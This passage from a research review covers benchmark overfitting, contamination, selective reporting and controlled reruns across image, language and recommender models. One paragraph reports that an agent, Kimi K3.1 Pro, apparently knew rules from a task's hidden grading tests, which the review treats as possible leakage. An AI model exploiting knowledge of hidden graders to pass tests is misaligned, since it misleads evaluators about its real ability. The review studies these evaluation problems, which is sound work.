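CIFAR-10's creators had taken their images from Tiny Images, a collection of 80 million small pictures filed under keywords. Recht and colleagues traced every CIFAR-10 image back to its keyword and drew new images in the same proportions. The proportions mattered because the mix of keywords within a class can be unexpected. For example, the most common keyword for "airplane" is "stealth bomber". One researcher took the role of the original student labellers and picked about 9,000 candidates, and another removed the unclear ones. After removing near-duplicates,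 they had a test set of 2,000 images, now known as CIFAR-10.1.

For ImageNet, the researchers downloaded 208,145 candidate images from the photo site Flickr, mostly from the year after the original collection ended. They sorted search results by upload date because Flickr's relevance ranking might rely on models trained on ImageNet. As with the original dataset, online workers then picked suitable images from grids, and at least ten workers judged each candidate. The share of workers who select an image is its selection frequency. The grids also contained original ImageNet images, so the researchers could choose new images with a similar spread of selection frequencies. ImageNetV2, the finished test set, has ten images for each of the 1,000 classes. The researchers ran no models on either new test set until it was finished.

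Every model did worse on the new images. The drops ranged from 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and from 11 to 14 points on ImageNet.

| Benchmark | Model | Original test | New test | Drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Random features (not deep learning) | 85.6% | 73.1% | 12.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | VGG | 93.0% | 84.9% | 8.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 95.9% | 89.7% | 6.2 |
| CIFAR-10 | PyramidNet with AutoAugment | 98.4% | 95.5% | 2.9 |
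| ImageNet | AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 12.5 |
| ImageNet | ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 11.3 |
| ImageNet | PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 10.7 |

Recht and colleagues split each drop into three parts:

drop = adaptivity gap + distribution gap + sampling gap

The adaptivity gap, which measures adaptive overfitting, is the old test score minus the accuracy the model would have on an unlimited supply of images like the old ones. The distribution gap is that accuracy minus the accuracy on an unlimited supply of images like the new ones, which may be systematically harder. The sampling gap is the difference due to chance in which new images ended up in the set. With 10,000 images, chance should move a score by no more than about a point, so the ImageNet drop must come from adaptive overfitting, harder images or both.

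### What the fitted lines show

One model's drop can't separate those two causes, but a whole series of models can. When the researchers plotted new scores against old ones, the points fell close to a straight line on each benchmark:

CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

Wide ResNet scored 95.9% on the original CIFAR-10 test. The line predicts a score of 1.69 × 95.9 − 72.7, or 89.4%, on the new test, and the model actually scored 89.7%.

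The slope is the number of points gained on the new test for each point gained on the old one. The best models lost the least accuracy on the new images. The PyramidNet scored 5.4 points higher than VGG on the old CIFAR-10 test and 10.6 points higher on the new one. If overfitting were serious, later models should have lost more, because they come from more rounds of tuning on the same images and their old scores would be more inflated. If half of every gain came from overfitting and the new images were no harder, the slope would be 0.5. If the latest gains came entirely from overfitting, the line would go flat at the top.

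A slope above 1 is weaker evidence than it looks, however, because a harder test leaves strong models more room to pull ahead. The log-odds scale adjusts for this. On that scale, the gain from the weakest to the strongest CIFAR-10 model in the table is 2.3 units on the old test and 2.1 on the new one. For ImageNet, the gains are 1.3 and 1.2, so on both benchmarks the gain is about a tenth smaller on the new test.

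That could be a trace of overfitting, but Recht and colleagues also describe a simple model that would produce it without any:

accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

Here s is a model's skill, μ is the average difficulty of the images, σ is how much their difficulty varies, and Φ is an S-shaped curve similar to the logistic curve. If the new images are harder on average, every model drops by the same amount on the stretched scale. If their difficulty also varies more, the differences between models shrink. So the fitted lines rule out the possibility that recent progress was mostly an illusion, but they can't exclude a small amount of adaptive overfitting.

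Tuning might also have inflated every model's score by the same few points, which would leave the slope unchanged. Recht and colleagues acknowledge this, but two of their results make a large constant effect unlikely. First, the scores of methods from before the deep-learning boom dropped about as much as those of many neural networks, or more. Second, the researchers retrained VGG after moving the official test images into the training set and holding out part of the original training set as the test. VGG scored between 93.5% and 94.0% on five such held-out parts, compared with 93.6% on the official test. If its design had become fitted to the official test images, it should have done worse on the others.

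Most of the drop therefore seems to come from harder images, though what makes them harder is unclear. Nine graduate students labelled the images that were hardest for models in the old and new CIFAR-10 sets, and did no worse on the new ones. A neural network trained to tell the two sets apart was right at most 53% of the time. About 8% of the original test images were near-duplicates of training images, but removing them would lower VGG's score by only 0.6 points.

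For ImageNet, the researchers built two more versions of the new test set from the same candidates, using images that more of the workers had selected. The main version had an average selection frequency (the share of workers who selected an image) of 0.73, and scores on it were an average of 11.8 points lower than on the original test. At 0.85 the drop was 3.2 points, and at 0.93 scores were 2.1 points higher than on the original. All three versions contained correctly labelled photographs from the same website, yet average scores differed by about 14 points between the lowest and highest selection frequencies. That is roughly the gap between the weakest and strongest of the networks that came after AlexNet.

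### A flaw in the matching

If selection frequency matters that much, a small mistake in matching it could produce a large drop in accuracy. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found such a mistake.

They explain it with coins. Pile A contains trick coins that always land heads, and pile B contains fair coins. You flip every coin ten times and keep the coins from pile B that landed heads every time. Their results match pile A's, but they are still fair coins, and ten more flips would show it. Flickr's raw search results are like pile B. Most are poorer examples of their class than the images in ImageNet, which had already been screened. With only about ten workers judging each image, some mediocre images got high marks by luck, and Recht and colleagues matched them with ImageNet images whose high marks were accurate.

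Engstrom and colleagues had 40 workers judge each image again. The original images now had an average selection frequency of 85.2%, and the new ones 80.7%. In the first study, the new images had scored higher, at 73% against 71%. The flaw also appeared in the first study's data. When they repeated the matching with five workers' judgements per image instead of ten, the drop grew from 12 points to 14.

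They then estimated how the models would score if the two sets matched. Reweighting the new images using the better measurements cut the average drop from 11.7 points to 5.7. Even 40 judgements contain some noise, and a statistical model that allowed for it cut the drop to 3.6 points, give or take 1.5. About two-thirds of the original drop was therefore an unintended result of how the researchers chose the images.

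The correction removes most of the drop, but it also weakens the argument from the slope, because the corrected slope of 1.01 ± 0.09 is no longer clearly above 1. A slope of 1 still means that gains carried over in full, and even the bottom of the range would mean losing only 8% of them. The remaining 3.6-point drop could come from overfitting, a real difference between the images, or differences between workers that the statistical model left out. Even if it were all overfitting, it would be small beside the 26-point gap between AlexNet and PNASNet. Nobody has made a similar correction for CIFAR-10, where the researchers picked images by hand and had no selection frequencies to match.

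### Lost digits, contests and deliberate cheating

In *Cold Case: The Lost MNIST Digits* (2019), Chhavi Yadav and Léon Bottou released a new MNIST test set made from recovered digits. They observed no overfitting on it, according to Mania and colleagues.

Kaggle, a website that hosts machine learning contests, offers a cleaner experiment because the organizers keep extra test data from the same source. The distribution gap should then be close to zero, so any large drop in scores would suggest adaptive overfitting. Rebecca Roelofs and colleagues examined about a hundred of these contests in 2019 and found little evidence of substantial overfitting, according to Arora and Zhang's summary. This is probably the best reason to think the unexplained part of the ImageNet drop isn't mainly overfitting either, although a contest lasts a much shorter time than ImageNet did.

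All of these studies look for inflated scores after the fact. In *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026) deliberately tuned models on the test set to measure the inflation. They trained 36,000 models on five benchmarks: CIFAR-10, a simplified MNIST called MNIST-1D, and three language tasks from the GLUE collection. In each run, they split the data afresh and trained one type of model with 30 random combinations of settings, such as the learning rate. They picked one winner by its score on a separate validation set, which is the proper way, and another by its score on the test set. They measured inflation as the difference between the two winners' test scores.

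The table shows the inflation on each benchmark, averaged over the eight types of model. The last column gives the standard error of a single score, calculated from the average accuracy.

| Benchmark | Test examples (approx.) | Average inflation | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 11,040 | 0.1 points | 0.2 points |
| CoLA (is a sentence grammatical?) | 1,763 | 0.6 points | 0.9 points |
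| MRPC (do two sentences mean the same?) | 750 | 1.3 points | 1.3 points |
| MNIST-1D | 736 | 1.1 points | 1.8 points |
| RTE (does one sentence follow from another?) | 509 | 1.8 points | 2.1 points |

Picking models on the test set inflated their scores by between half and one standard error on every benchmark, so the amount of inflation depended mostly on the size of the test set. The inflation was tiny on CIFAR-10 and disappeared on the new images in CIFAR-10.1, where models picked on the original test set averaged 86.12% and properly picked models averaged 86.16%.

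Rankings hardly changed when every model was tuned on the test set. The best model stayed the best on all five benchmarks, and only two pairs of adjacent models swapped places, both with differences well within the noise. When only one model was tuned on the test set, it would have overtaken a rival in 18 of the 40 combinations of model and benchmark. Fregonara and colleagues also cite a 2026 audit of leaderboards for predicting how drugs behave in the body, in which one model deliberately tuned on the test set climbed into the top ranks.

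The experiment is milder than real life in one way, because it used thirty random settings, each chosen independently, whereas thousands of researchers spent a decade building on each other's published results. Unlike the new test sets, which measure what happened to the whole field, it measures only the effect of careless tuning within one project.

### What a near copy cannot show

Even a small inflation of scores matters on a plateau, where the gains are small too. Five of the CIFAR-10 models that Recht and colleagues tested scored between 96.9% and 97.1% on the original images. On the new images they scored between 91.4% and 93.0%, and the model that had been last of the five came second. With only 2,000 new images, each new score has a margin of error of about 1.2 points, so the new order is no more trustworthy than the old one. The replications confirm that a model at 97% is better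 than one at 93%, but not that a record of 97.1% was an advance on 97.0%.

A good replication also reproduces the original test's peculiarities. The audits found that some of the later gains on ImageNet came from learning the labellers' habits. The new test set was built with the same search terms and the same kind of picture grids, so a model that had learned those habits would probably benefit from them again. A slope near 1 therefore doesn't show whether a gain came from learning these habits or from better recognition of objects.

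A model's success on a near copy of a benchmark is weak evidence about how it will do on other tasks. ImageNetV2 has the same 1,000 classes as ImageNet, the same source of photographs and nearly the same instructions to workers, yet a slight change in which photographs qualified moved scores by several points. Hospital scans and images from a car's camera differ from ImageNet far more than ImageNetV2 does. Recht and colleagues cite research in which better ImageNet models usually did better on other image datasets too, but only after further training on each one. That is encouraging evidence about the methods, but it does not show how the models would do on new kinds of images without that training.

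The results may not extend to language models either. Image classifiers of the 2010s learned from fixed training sets, so a test could influence them mainly through their designers' choices. Language models learn from text collected across the internet, so there is also a risk of contamination, where test questions appear in the training data.

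## Leaked questions and training for the test in language models

Most public benchmarks are on the web, often with their answers, so a language model's training data may include test questions even if nobody intended it. Anyone could compare ImageNet's training photographs with its test photographs, but few developers of leading language models publish their training data. Zhang, Klyman and colleagues (2025) point out in *Position* that, for most models, there are no public figures on how much the training data overlaps with the tests.

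Benchmark scores can rise in three ways without a matching gain in the skill the benchmark is meant to measure. In contamination, also called leakage, the test questions appear in the model's training data. In training on the test task, a developer trains the model on similar questions in the same format, but not on the test questions themselves. In selective reporting, a developer tests many versions of a model and publishes only the best result.

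*Benchmark Contamination* (Angulo, Yeste and Espinos-Morato, 2026) sorts leaks into five types according to which safeguard fails against them, and concludes that keeping a test set private stops only the most direct type. In another type, a model comes across the answers while taking the test. The types that private tests don't stop might help explain why Akhtar and colleagues found no benefit from keeping tests private, although their four private benchmarks were too few to tell.

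### A fresh copy of an arithmetic test

GSM8K is a set of about 8,500 grade-school math word problems that OpenAI released in 2021. By mid-2024, the top models solved over 95% of the test problems. To find out how much of this was memorization, Zhang, Da and colleagues had people write a matching set, GSM1k, without help from any language model (*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, 2024).

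Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and wrote a new one that needed about the same number of steps. A second person solved it without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded it if the two answers differed. After a quality audit, they removed more problems so that the answers would be similar in size to GSM8K's, which left 1,205 of the 2,108 problems.

The researchers tested whether the new problems were simply harder than the old ones. People who tried to pick out the one new problem among five were right 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Fourteen others solved an average of 4.36 new problems and 4.07 old ones in 15 minutes, though this test was too small to detect a modest difference. Two language models that predate GSM8K did about equally well on both sets, but neither could solve many problems of this kind. The researchers also threw out new problems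 on which two people disagreed, which would tend to make the new set easier, so extra difficulty probably doesn't explain the drops.

Scores fell by up to 8 points on the new problems in GSM1k, and the drops were concentrated in certain model families. Nearly all of Microsoft's Phi models and Mistral's models did worse on GSM1k. The GPT, Gemini and Claude models scored about the same on both sets, and some Claude models did slightly better on the new one.

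The leading developers may have filtered their training data more carefully, or their models may have been good enough to solve the problems whether or not they had seen them. Zhang and colleagues lean towards the second explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap and the company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for that model alone. The argument is reasonable but relies on a single company. Models with inflated scores could still do real arithmetic. Phi-2 lost 6 points on the new problems but solved more than half of them.

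Leakage caused only part of the drop in scores. The researchers measured the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K test, since models usually assign a higher probability to text they have seen. The correlation between this probability and the drop in score was only 0.36. The Llemma models, whose public training data included a few GSM8K problems, showed almost no drop. Math-Shepherd, which was trained on synthetic data about the steps in solutions, had one of the largest drops even though it assigned the test text a relatively low probability. It may have learned how to solve GSM8K problems without seeing the test questions.

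### Problems newer than the model

Evaluators can also use questions that did not exist when the model was trained. *LiveCodeBench* (2024) does this for programming by continually adding new problems. If a model's score drops sharply on problems published after its training data ends, leakage is a likely cause. If models with different cutoff dates all drop at the same point, the problems probably got harder. *LiveCodeBench* reported signs of leakage and of overfitting to the older HumanEval test.

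Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) took the same approach to mathematics in *MathArena*, testing models within hours or days of each new contest. They also compared scores on the 2024 and 2025 editions of the AIME, an American high-school contest with 30 problems a year. They used human contestants' scores to allow for differences in difficulty. If contestants at a given rank scored 5 points lower in 2025, for example, a model at that level should also score about 5 points lower.

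Many models scored 10 to 20 points higher on the 2024 problems than this correction predicted, and QwQ-Preview-32B scored about 40 points higher. The gap was much smaller on HMMT, a less prominent contest whose problems are probably less common in training data.

The correction assumes that whatever makes a contest harder for people makes it equally harder for models. The AIME also has only 30 problems a year, so the 2024 contest may have suited models by chance, which would raise all their scores together. But that wouldn't explain why QwQ-Preview-32B stood so far above the others, so leakage or heavy training on old contests is the better explanation, at least for that model.

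Even new contests can contain problems similar to ones already online. The researchers found similar versions of eight of the 2025 AIME problems online, but only one of the HMMT problems. Most of these were easy and had little effect on the results.

The same study found very large gains on recent problems. On the February 2025 HMMT, models released before September 2024 scored below 10%, while GPT-5 scored 88.3% and Grok 4 scored 92.5%. The top 1% of human contestants scored 66.8%. GPT-5 and Grok 4 came out after the contest, so leakage might have helped them. But even a boost as large as the typical one on the 2024 AIME would explain at most a quarter of the roughly 80-point rise.

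### Practising the kind of question

In *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024) study what happens when developers prepare models for a type of question without using the test itself. They compare this to the altitude training some runners did before the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City, which was legal but gave them an advantage over runners who hadn't done it. They propose giving every model the same preparation before comparing scores.

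They tested 56 base models, which are models that have not yet had any training as chat assistants. They divided them at November 2023, around the time when developers' reports began to mention practices such as adding question-and-answer data to the main training text. Then they fitted this formula:

accuracy = r + α × max(0, log C − c) + θ × N

Here r is the score from guessing, C is the training compute, c is the point on the log scale where scores start to rise above guessing, and α is how fast they rise after that. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' lead at equal compute. That lead was about 7 points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

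The researchers then gave every model the same extra training. For MMLU they used about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from other benchmarks, and for GSM8K about 600,000 mathematics problems. The older models improved far more than the newer ones, and the newer models' lead shrank until it was no longer statistically significant.

A second experiment shows that leaked questions were probably not the main reason for the lead on MMLU. Evaluators usually score ARC and HellaSwag, two other question sets, by checking which answer text the model gives the highest probability. Newer models had no significant lead when scored this way. When the researchers presented the same questions as lettered multiple-choice items, newer models led by about as much as on MMLU. When they scored MMLU without the letters, the lead disappeared. Newer models were therefore better at choosing a letter, but they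 didn't clearly know more than older models trained with the same compute.

The GSM8K result is harder to interpret because training on 600,000 problems could teach a model arithmetic as well as the format of the test. The 19-point lead may have been a real improvement in solving word problems, but older models could have gained as much from the same training. The result is evidence against crediting the lead to a better architecture or a generally better training method.

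When models were equally prepared for the test, the apparent gain since November 2023 in performance for a given amount of compute was about one-sixth as large. The calculation leaves out gains from using more compute, so it doesn't show that five-sixths of all progress was an illusion. The models also predate the reasoning models that achieved the large gains in *MathArena*.

### Choosing which result to publish

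Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is a website where visitors enter a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. Visitors can ask anything, so there is no fixed set of questions to leak. Arena converts the votes into scores using the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance that model A beats model B is a / (a + b), where a and b are the models' strengths.

Developers can still choose which entry to publish. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined about two million votes and found that Meta had tested 27 private variants in the month before it released Llama 4. The site let developers withhold the scores of variants they did not release. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, an AI company whose models compete on the site.

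"The Leaderboard Illusion" describes a test of how much a developer can raise its best score on Chatbot Arena by entering several versions of a model. Two identical copies of one Cohere model, entered under different names, scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

LMArena replies in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the gap between the identical copies is within the margin of error. That is true, but a developer who publishes only the highest score benefits from this noise. If each score has a margin of error of about 21 points either way, as in this experiment, the best of 27 identical entries will score about 21 points too high on average.

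The size of the boost in practice is disputed. *The Leaderboard Illusion* reports a simulated boost of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. LMArena, which ran the site, objects that these numbers depend on an arbitrary assumption about how much the variants differ. It estimates a boost of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, falling to zero as new votes come in.

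Fresh votes remove the benefit of luck, but not the benefit of choosing, from many variants, the one whose style voters like best. LMArena sees this choice as a way to help developers find their best model. That argument is weaker if the winning variant isn't the one people can download. In an April 2025 statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena described Meta's experimental Llama 4 entry as "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and said that Meta should have made this clearer. It then added the openly released version for comparison.

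LMArena also denies favouring large companies. It says that any developer may test variants if there is capacity, and that its policy has been public since March 2024. Singh and colleagues found no private variants from academic laboratories, which may mean that few of these laboratories knew about the option. The April 2026 version of the policy, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still allows several private variants, but Arena marks their scores as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release.

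Developers can also train models for Arena, because they receive some of its prompts and votes. In another experiment, the Cohere-led group trained copies of one model on data containing different shares of Arena data. The win rate against a fixed rival on ArenaHard, a set of 500 Arena prompts, was 23.5% with no Arena data, 42.7% with a 30% share and 49.9% with a 70% share. MMLU scores fell slightly as the share rose.

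LMArena points out that ArenaHard uses a language model as the judge, so the result doesn't show how much live votes would change. The MMLU scores also don't show whether the gain was real, since practice in answering people's requests could make a model a better assistant without teaching it more facts. Still, the experiment shows that access to data from a benchmark can be a large advantage on similar questions.

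### Leakage in the models of 2026

Some current models can recite whole tests. In *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave four open base models a few solved examples and a test question, then let each model keep writing after its answer. They counted another question as leaked only if it was not in the prompt and the model wrote it out in full, with any answer options and the official answer. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base wrote out HumanEval problems one after another in the order of the test and copied a spelling mistake from it. This suggests that its training data included the dataset itself, not just scattered questions from web pages.

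The table compares average scores on 20 benchmarks before and after the researchers marked every recited question wrong.

| Base model | HumanEval problems recited | Original average | Average with recited questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 78.0 | 76.5 |

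ERNIE drops from first place to last, but the adjusted scores can understate a model's ability because they give no credit for leaked questions it could have solved without the leak. The 16.6-point drop is therefore the most that the recited questions could have added to ERNIE's average.

According to the published figures, ERNIE recited 80.1% of the questions on GSM8K and got about 92% of those right, compared with about 86% of the rest. On OpenBookQA, a science quiz, it got about 99% of the recited questions right and about 97% of the rest. These small gaps could mean that leakage made little difference, but the questions ERNIE didn't recite may also have been in its training data. It also got about 8% of the recited GSM8K questions wrong, so a model that can recite an answer doesn't always use it.

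Signs of leakage are less direct in agents. Qin and colleagues tested Kimi K3.1 Pro on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of computer tasks with hidden grading tests. One task asked for a harmony in the style of Bach. When the researchers prompted the model to list its instructions, it included four vocal ranges that the task specified only in its hidden tests. Vocal ranges are common textbook knowledge, so this example is weak evidence by itself. But during ordinary attempts, an automatic judge found possible hidden rules in 9 of 63 tasks for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 1 of 63 for the earlier Kimi K3. Kimi K3.1 Pro may be better at guessing what a grader would check, but leakage is a serious possibility.

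The same researchers ran two agents on 89 familiar programming tasks and on versions of them with changed requirements or starting code. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell from 83.8% to 68.0%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's fell from 75.8% to 62.5%. The agents may have learned habits that suit the original tasks, but the changes may also have made the tasks harder. Either could explain why models from two companies had similar drops.

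In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) measured how exposure affects scores in a controlled experiment with 2,048 new programming tasks. Each task had four possible answers, and the right one depended on an invented fact that nobody could work out from the question. Singh trained two versions of each model, giving each version the facts for a different half of the tasks, to compare every task with and without exposure.

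Exposure to the tasks raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points from about 25%, the level expected from guessing. Most of the gain remained when the tasks were reworded, and 2.8 to 5.6 points remained after a deeper change to their structure. Paraphrasing a test is therefore not a reliable defence against leakage. The effect on real benchmarks could be much larger or smaller, because real questions usually allow some reasoning and the result depends on how strongly the training affects the model.

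Exposure to test questions may matter much less in heavily trained models. *The Contamination Paradox* cites a 2025 study by Bordt and colleagues that found little or no effect in models trained on unusually large amounts of text for their size, as frontier models often are. The paper explains that memorization depends on a model's capacity and on how much its training loss would fall if it memorized the test. A few copies of a test in a huge body of text may therefore have little effect. ERNIE's long recitations suggest much heavier exposure.

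Leakage probably doesn't explain most of frontier models' large recent gains. The leading models of 2024 did equally well on GSM1k, and their successors did far better on recent contest problems. But leakage can easily account for a lead of a few points, and for much more on an old public test. The audit of base models did not include any from Anthropic, OpenAI or Google. OpenAI had earlier found memorized SWE-bench Verified fixes in every leading model it probed, but it is still unknown how much such memorization affects the newest closed models' scores.

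### How leakage bends a score curve

Suppose a model has memorized a share L of the questions and always gets them right. If its accuracy on the others is a, then

score = L + (1 − L) × a

Suppose a model scores 70% on a benchmark without having seen any of the questions in training. If the next model is no better but has memorized the answers to 40% of the questions, it scores 82% (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.7), a 12-point rise with no gain in ability.

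The same leak also makes real progress look smaller. If accuracy on the other questions improves by 10 points, from 70% to 80%, the score rises by only 6, from 82% to 88%. If the model had memorized 96% of the questions, going from 0% to 100% on the rest would add only 4 points.

A developer who removes leaked questions from the training data can also produce a false plateau. Suppose the record is 82%, set by the model that memorized 40% of the test and has a true accuracy of 70%. A new model trained without the leaked questions has a true accuracy of 80%, which is 10 points better, but it scores below the inflated record, so the best-score curve stays flat.

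The effects of leakage depend on which questions leak. *The Benchmark Ceiling* argues that easy questions are more likely to appear in training data, because specialists write the hard ones under more controlled conditions and fewer copies circulate. If so, leakage makes a benchmark even more dependent on its few hard questions to separate the best models. But hard questions can also leak. ERNIE reproduced from memory more than a third of the main set of GPQA, a graduate-level science test.

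Training models on the test format can make scores rise and then level off, even if no questions have leaked. When a developer first adds multiple-choice questions to training, the model may gain several points on MMLU. Later models with the same training keep that gain but can't repeat it, so scores rise more slowly even if the models' knowledge keeps improving at the same rate.

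## Rerunning old and new methods under the same conditions

When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues gave older and newer language models the same preparation for a test, most of the newer models' lead disappeared. Researchers in several other fields have made similar controlled comparisons. They retrain old and new methods on the same data, tune each with the same effort, and score them the same way. If the new method's published lead shrinks, something other than the method produced part of it.

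Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021), in *ResNet strikes back*, put the problem as a formula:

accuracy = f(A, T, N)

A model's benchmark score depends on its architecture, its training recipe and noise, which includes the luck of keeping the best of many attempts. A paper about a new architecture often compares the new model's score with one from an older paper, so the training recipe has usually changed along with the architecture.

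### An old image network with a new recipe

ResNet-50 is an image-recognition network from 2015 that researchers still use as a standard of comparison. Before the rerun, papers had reported ImageNet scores for it from 75.2% to 79.5%, depending on the training recipe. Wightman and colleagues looked for the best recipe that used no extra data and left the network unchanged. They published three versions, named A1 to A3, which differ mainly in how long the network is trained.

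| Recipe | Passes through the training images | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Original (2015) | 90 | 75.3% |
| PyTorch software library | 90 | 76.1% |
| A3 | 100, with smaller images | 78.1% |
| A2 | 300 | 79.8% |
| A1 | 600 | 80.4% |

The fairest starting point is 76.1%, because the rerun used PyTorch's version of the network, which differs slightly from the original. The new recipe therefore added 4.3 points. (The 80.4% comes from a single run, and ten runs averaged 80.2%.)

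Part of the gain came from longer training, since A1 made more than six times as many passes through the images as the old recipe. But A3 scored 2 points higher than the old recipe while processing only slightly more than half as many pixels, so nearly half of the improvement needed no extra computation on images.

The new recipes blend pairs of training images, distort images at random, and lower the learning rate (the size of each adjustment to the network) gradually instead of in steps. They also use a different optimizer and treat each of the 1,000 classes as a separate yes-or-no question. No single change explains the whole gain. In tests on A2, going back to the usual way of measuring error lowered the score by about 0.7 points, leaving out repeated copies of each image lowered it by about 0.3, and reducing the learning rate from 0.005 to 0.002 lowered it by 1.6. These differences are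 probably not due to chance, because scores from 100 runs that differed only in their random starting conditions had a standard deviation of 0.1 points.

The gain also carried over to new photographs. The line that Recht and colleagues fitted to older models predicts 69.0% on ImageNetV2 for a network that scores 80.4% on ImageNet, and the retrained ResNet-50 scored 68.7%. In their study, the much deeper ResNet-152 scored only 67.0% with its old training.

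ResNet-50's successors have a smaller lead over it when the networks are all trained with the newer A1 recipe. ResNet-50-D, a modified version of the network, had a published score of 79.3%, 3.2 points above the PyTorch figure for ResNet-50. When both networks used A1, the lead was 0.3 points. Making the network deeper had a clearer benefit. ResNet-152 led ResNet-50 by 2.2 points with the old recipes and by 1.6 with A1.

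The rerun also matters for interpreting plateaus, because a published score is only a lower limit on what a method can do, and an old score may be far below the method's best. ResNet-50's design can score at least 4 points higher than its old result in the mid-70s.

### Thirteen years of metric learning

Metric learning trains a network to place similar images close together, for uses such as image search and face recognition. Much of the research concerns the loss function, the formula that measures the network's error during training. Two classic versions date from 2006. The contrastive loss pulls matching pairs of images together and pushes other pairs apart. The triplet loss compares one image with a matching and a non-matching image at the same time.

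Many later papers reported that their methods more than doubled the accuracy of the contrastive loss. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020), in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*, found that many of these comparisons were unfair:

- A widely cited 2017 paper used a ResNet-50 network, while its rivals had used the weaker GoogleNet. On a dataset of bird photographs, ResNet-50 started 7.6 points ahead, before any metric learning.
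- Some papers gave the network more numbers with which to describe each image, which raises accuracy with any loss.
- Some used a better way of cropping training images than the one they described. The code for one 2019 paper also froze part of the network, a step worth 2 points that the paper did not mention.
- Most papers had no separate validation set, so researchers chose settings and stopping points by looking at test scores.

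The old methods also had poor implementations. A 2016 paper used only a tiny fraction of the available pairs and triplets in each batch of images, and set the triplet loss's main parameter to 1 when the best value is usually about 0.1. Later papers kept citing the low scores it reported instead of retesting the old losses.

Musgrave and colleagues reran every loss with the same network, image cropping, batch size and optimizer. They tried 50 combinations of settings for each loss, chose among them without using the test set, and repeated the final training ten times. The table gives the share of test images whose nearest neighbour belonged to the same class, with four networks combined.

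| Dataset | No metric learning | Contrastive loss (2006) | Best of the later methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| CUB200 (birds) | 51.1% | 68.1% | 67.7% |
| Cars196 (cars) | 46.9% | 81.8% | 85.5% |
| Stanford Online Products | 50.7% | 73.1% | 76.2% |

On the bird photographs, the 2006 method, contrastive loss, beat all its successors. On the other two datasets, the best later method was ahead by 3 to 4 points, a relative improvement of less than 5%. Musgrave and colleagues describe the trend from 2006 to 2019 as relatively flat, which is fair in comparison with the published claims but slightly understates the later gains. On Cars196, the best later method made about a fifth fewer mistakes than contrastive loss, a difference much larger than the margin of error.

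### Language models, image generators and recommenders

Reruns in other fields found similar problems. Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2017), in *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, retested the LSTM, a 1997 network design that reads text one word at a time. They measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. On the Penn Treebank news text, the best earlier LSTM of similar size had scored 69.0. Two newer designs had done better, with 65.4 for the recurrent highway network and 62.4 for a design found by computer search.

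Melis and colleagues used an automatic tuner to try well over a thousand combinations of settings. With 24 million parameters each, the LSTM reached a perplexity of 58.3 (lower is better), the computer-designed network 59.7 and the highway network 62.2, so the old design beat both of its replacements. The researchers estimated that a difference of 1.0 is reliable in this setup, so the LSTM's lead over the computer-designed network was real but small.

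They think the highway network gained much less than the LSTM from the extra tuning because its inventors had already tuned it more thoroughly, which is hard to avoid while developing a method. Honest comparisons may go wrong most often because inventors spend far more time tuning their own method than its rivals.

*Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2017) compared seven versions of the generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains one network to create images that a second network can't tell from real ones. Every version used the same architecture and was tested with 100 random combinations of settings on each of four datasets. Most reached similar scores with enough tuning, and a "bad" version with a lot of tuning could beat a "good" one with little.

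Lucic and colleagues concluded that no other GAN they tested consistently beat one of the two original versions from 2014. Their results give some reason to doubt this. They measured the distance between real and generated images, where lower is better, and the Wasserstein GAN scored better than that original version on all four datasets. The difference was negligible on handwritten digits (6.7 against 6.8) but large on celebrity faces (41.3 against 55.0). A third version did even better on faces (30.0) but was the worst of the seven GANs on handwritten digits (20.3). The choice of method clearly mattered on particular datasets, although tuning also mattered a great deal.

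*Are We Really Making Much Progress?* (Ferrari Dacrema, Cremonesi and Jannach, 2019) examined 18 neural-network methods for recommending products or films, taken from the proceedings of four leading conferences. The researchers could reproduce only seven with reasonable effort. After some tuning, simple methods, such as recommending what similar customers liked, often beat six of the seven. In one case, recommending the five most popular items to everyone included the right one 54% of the time, compared with 42% for the neural network. A larger follow-up, *A Troubling Analysis of Reproducibility and Progress in Recommender Systems Research* (Ferrari Dacrema, Boglio and colleagues, 2019), found that simple methods could beat 11 of 12 reproducible neural methods.

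### How much a simple method already achieves

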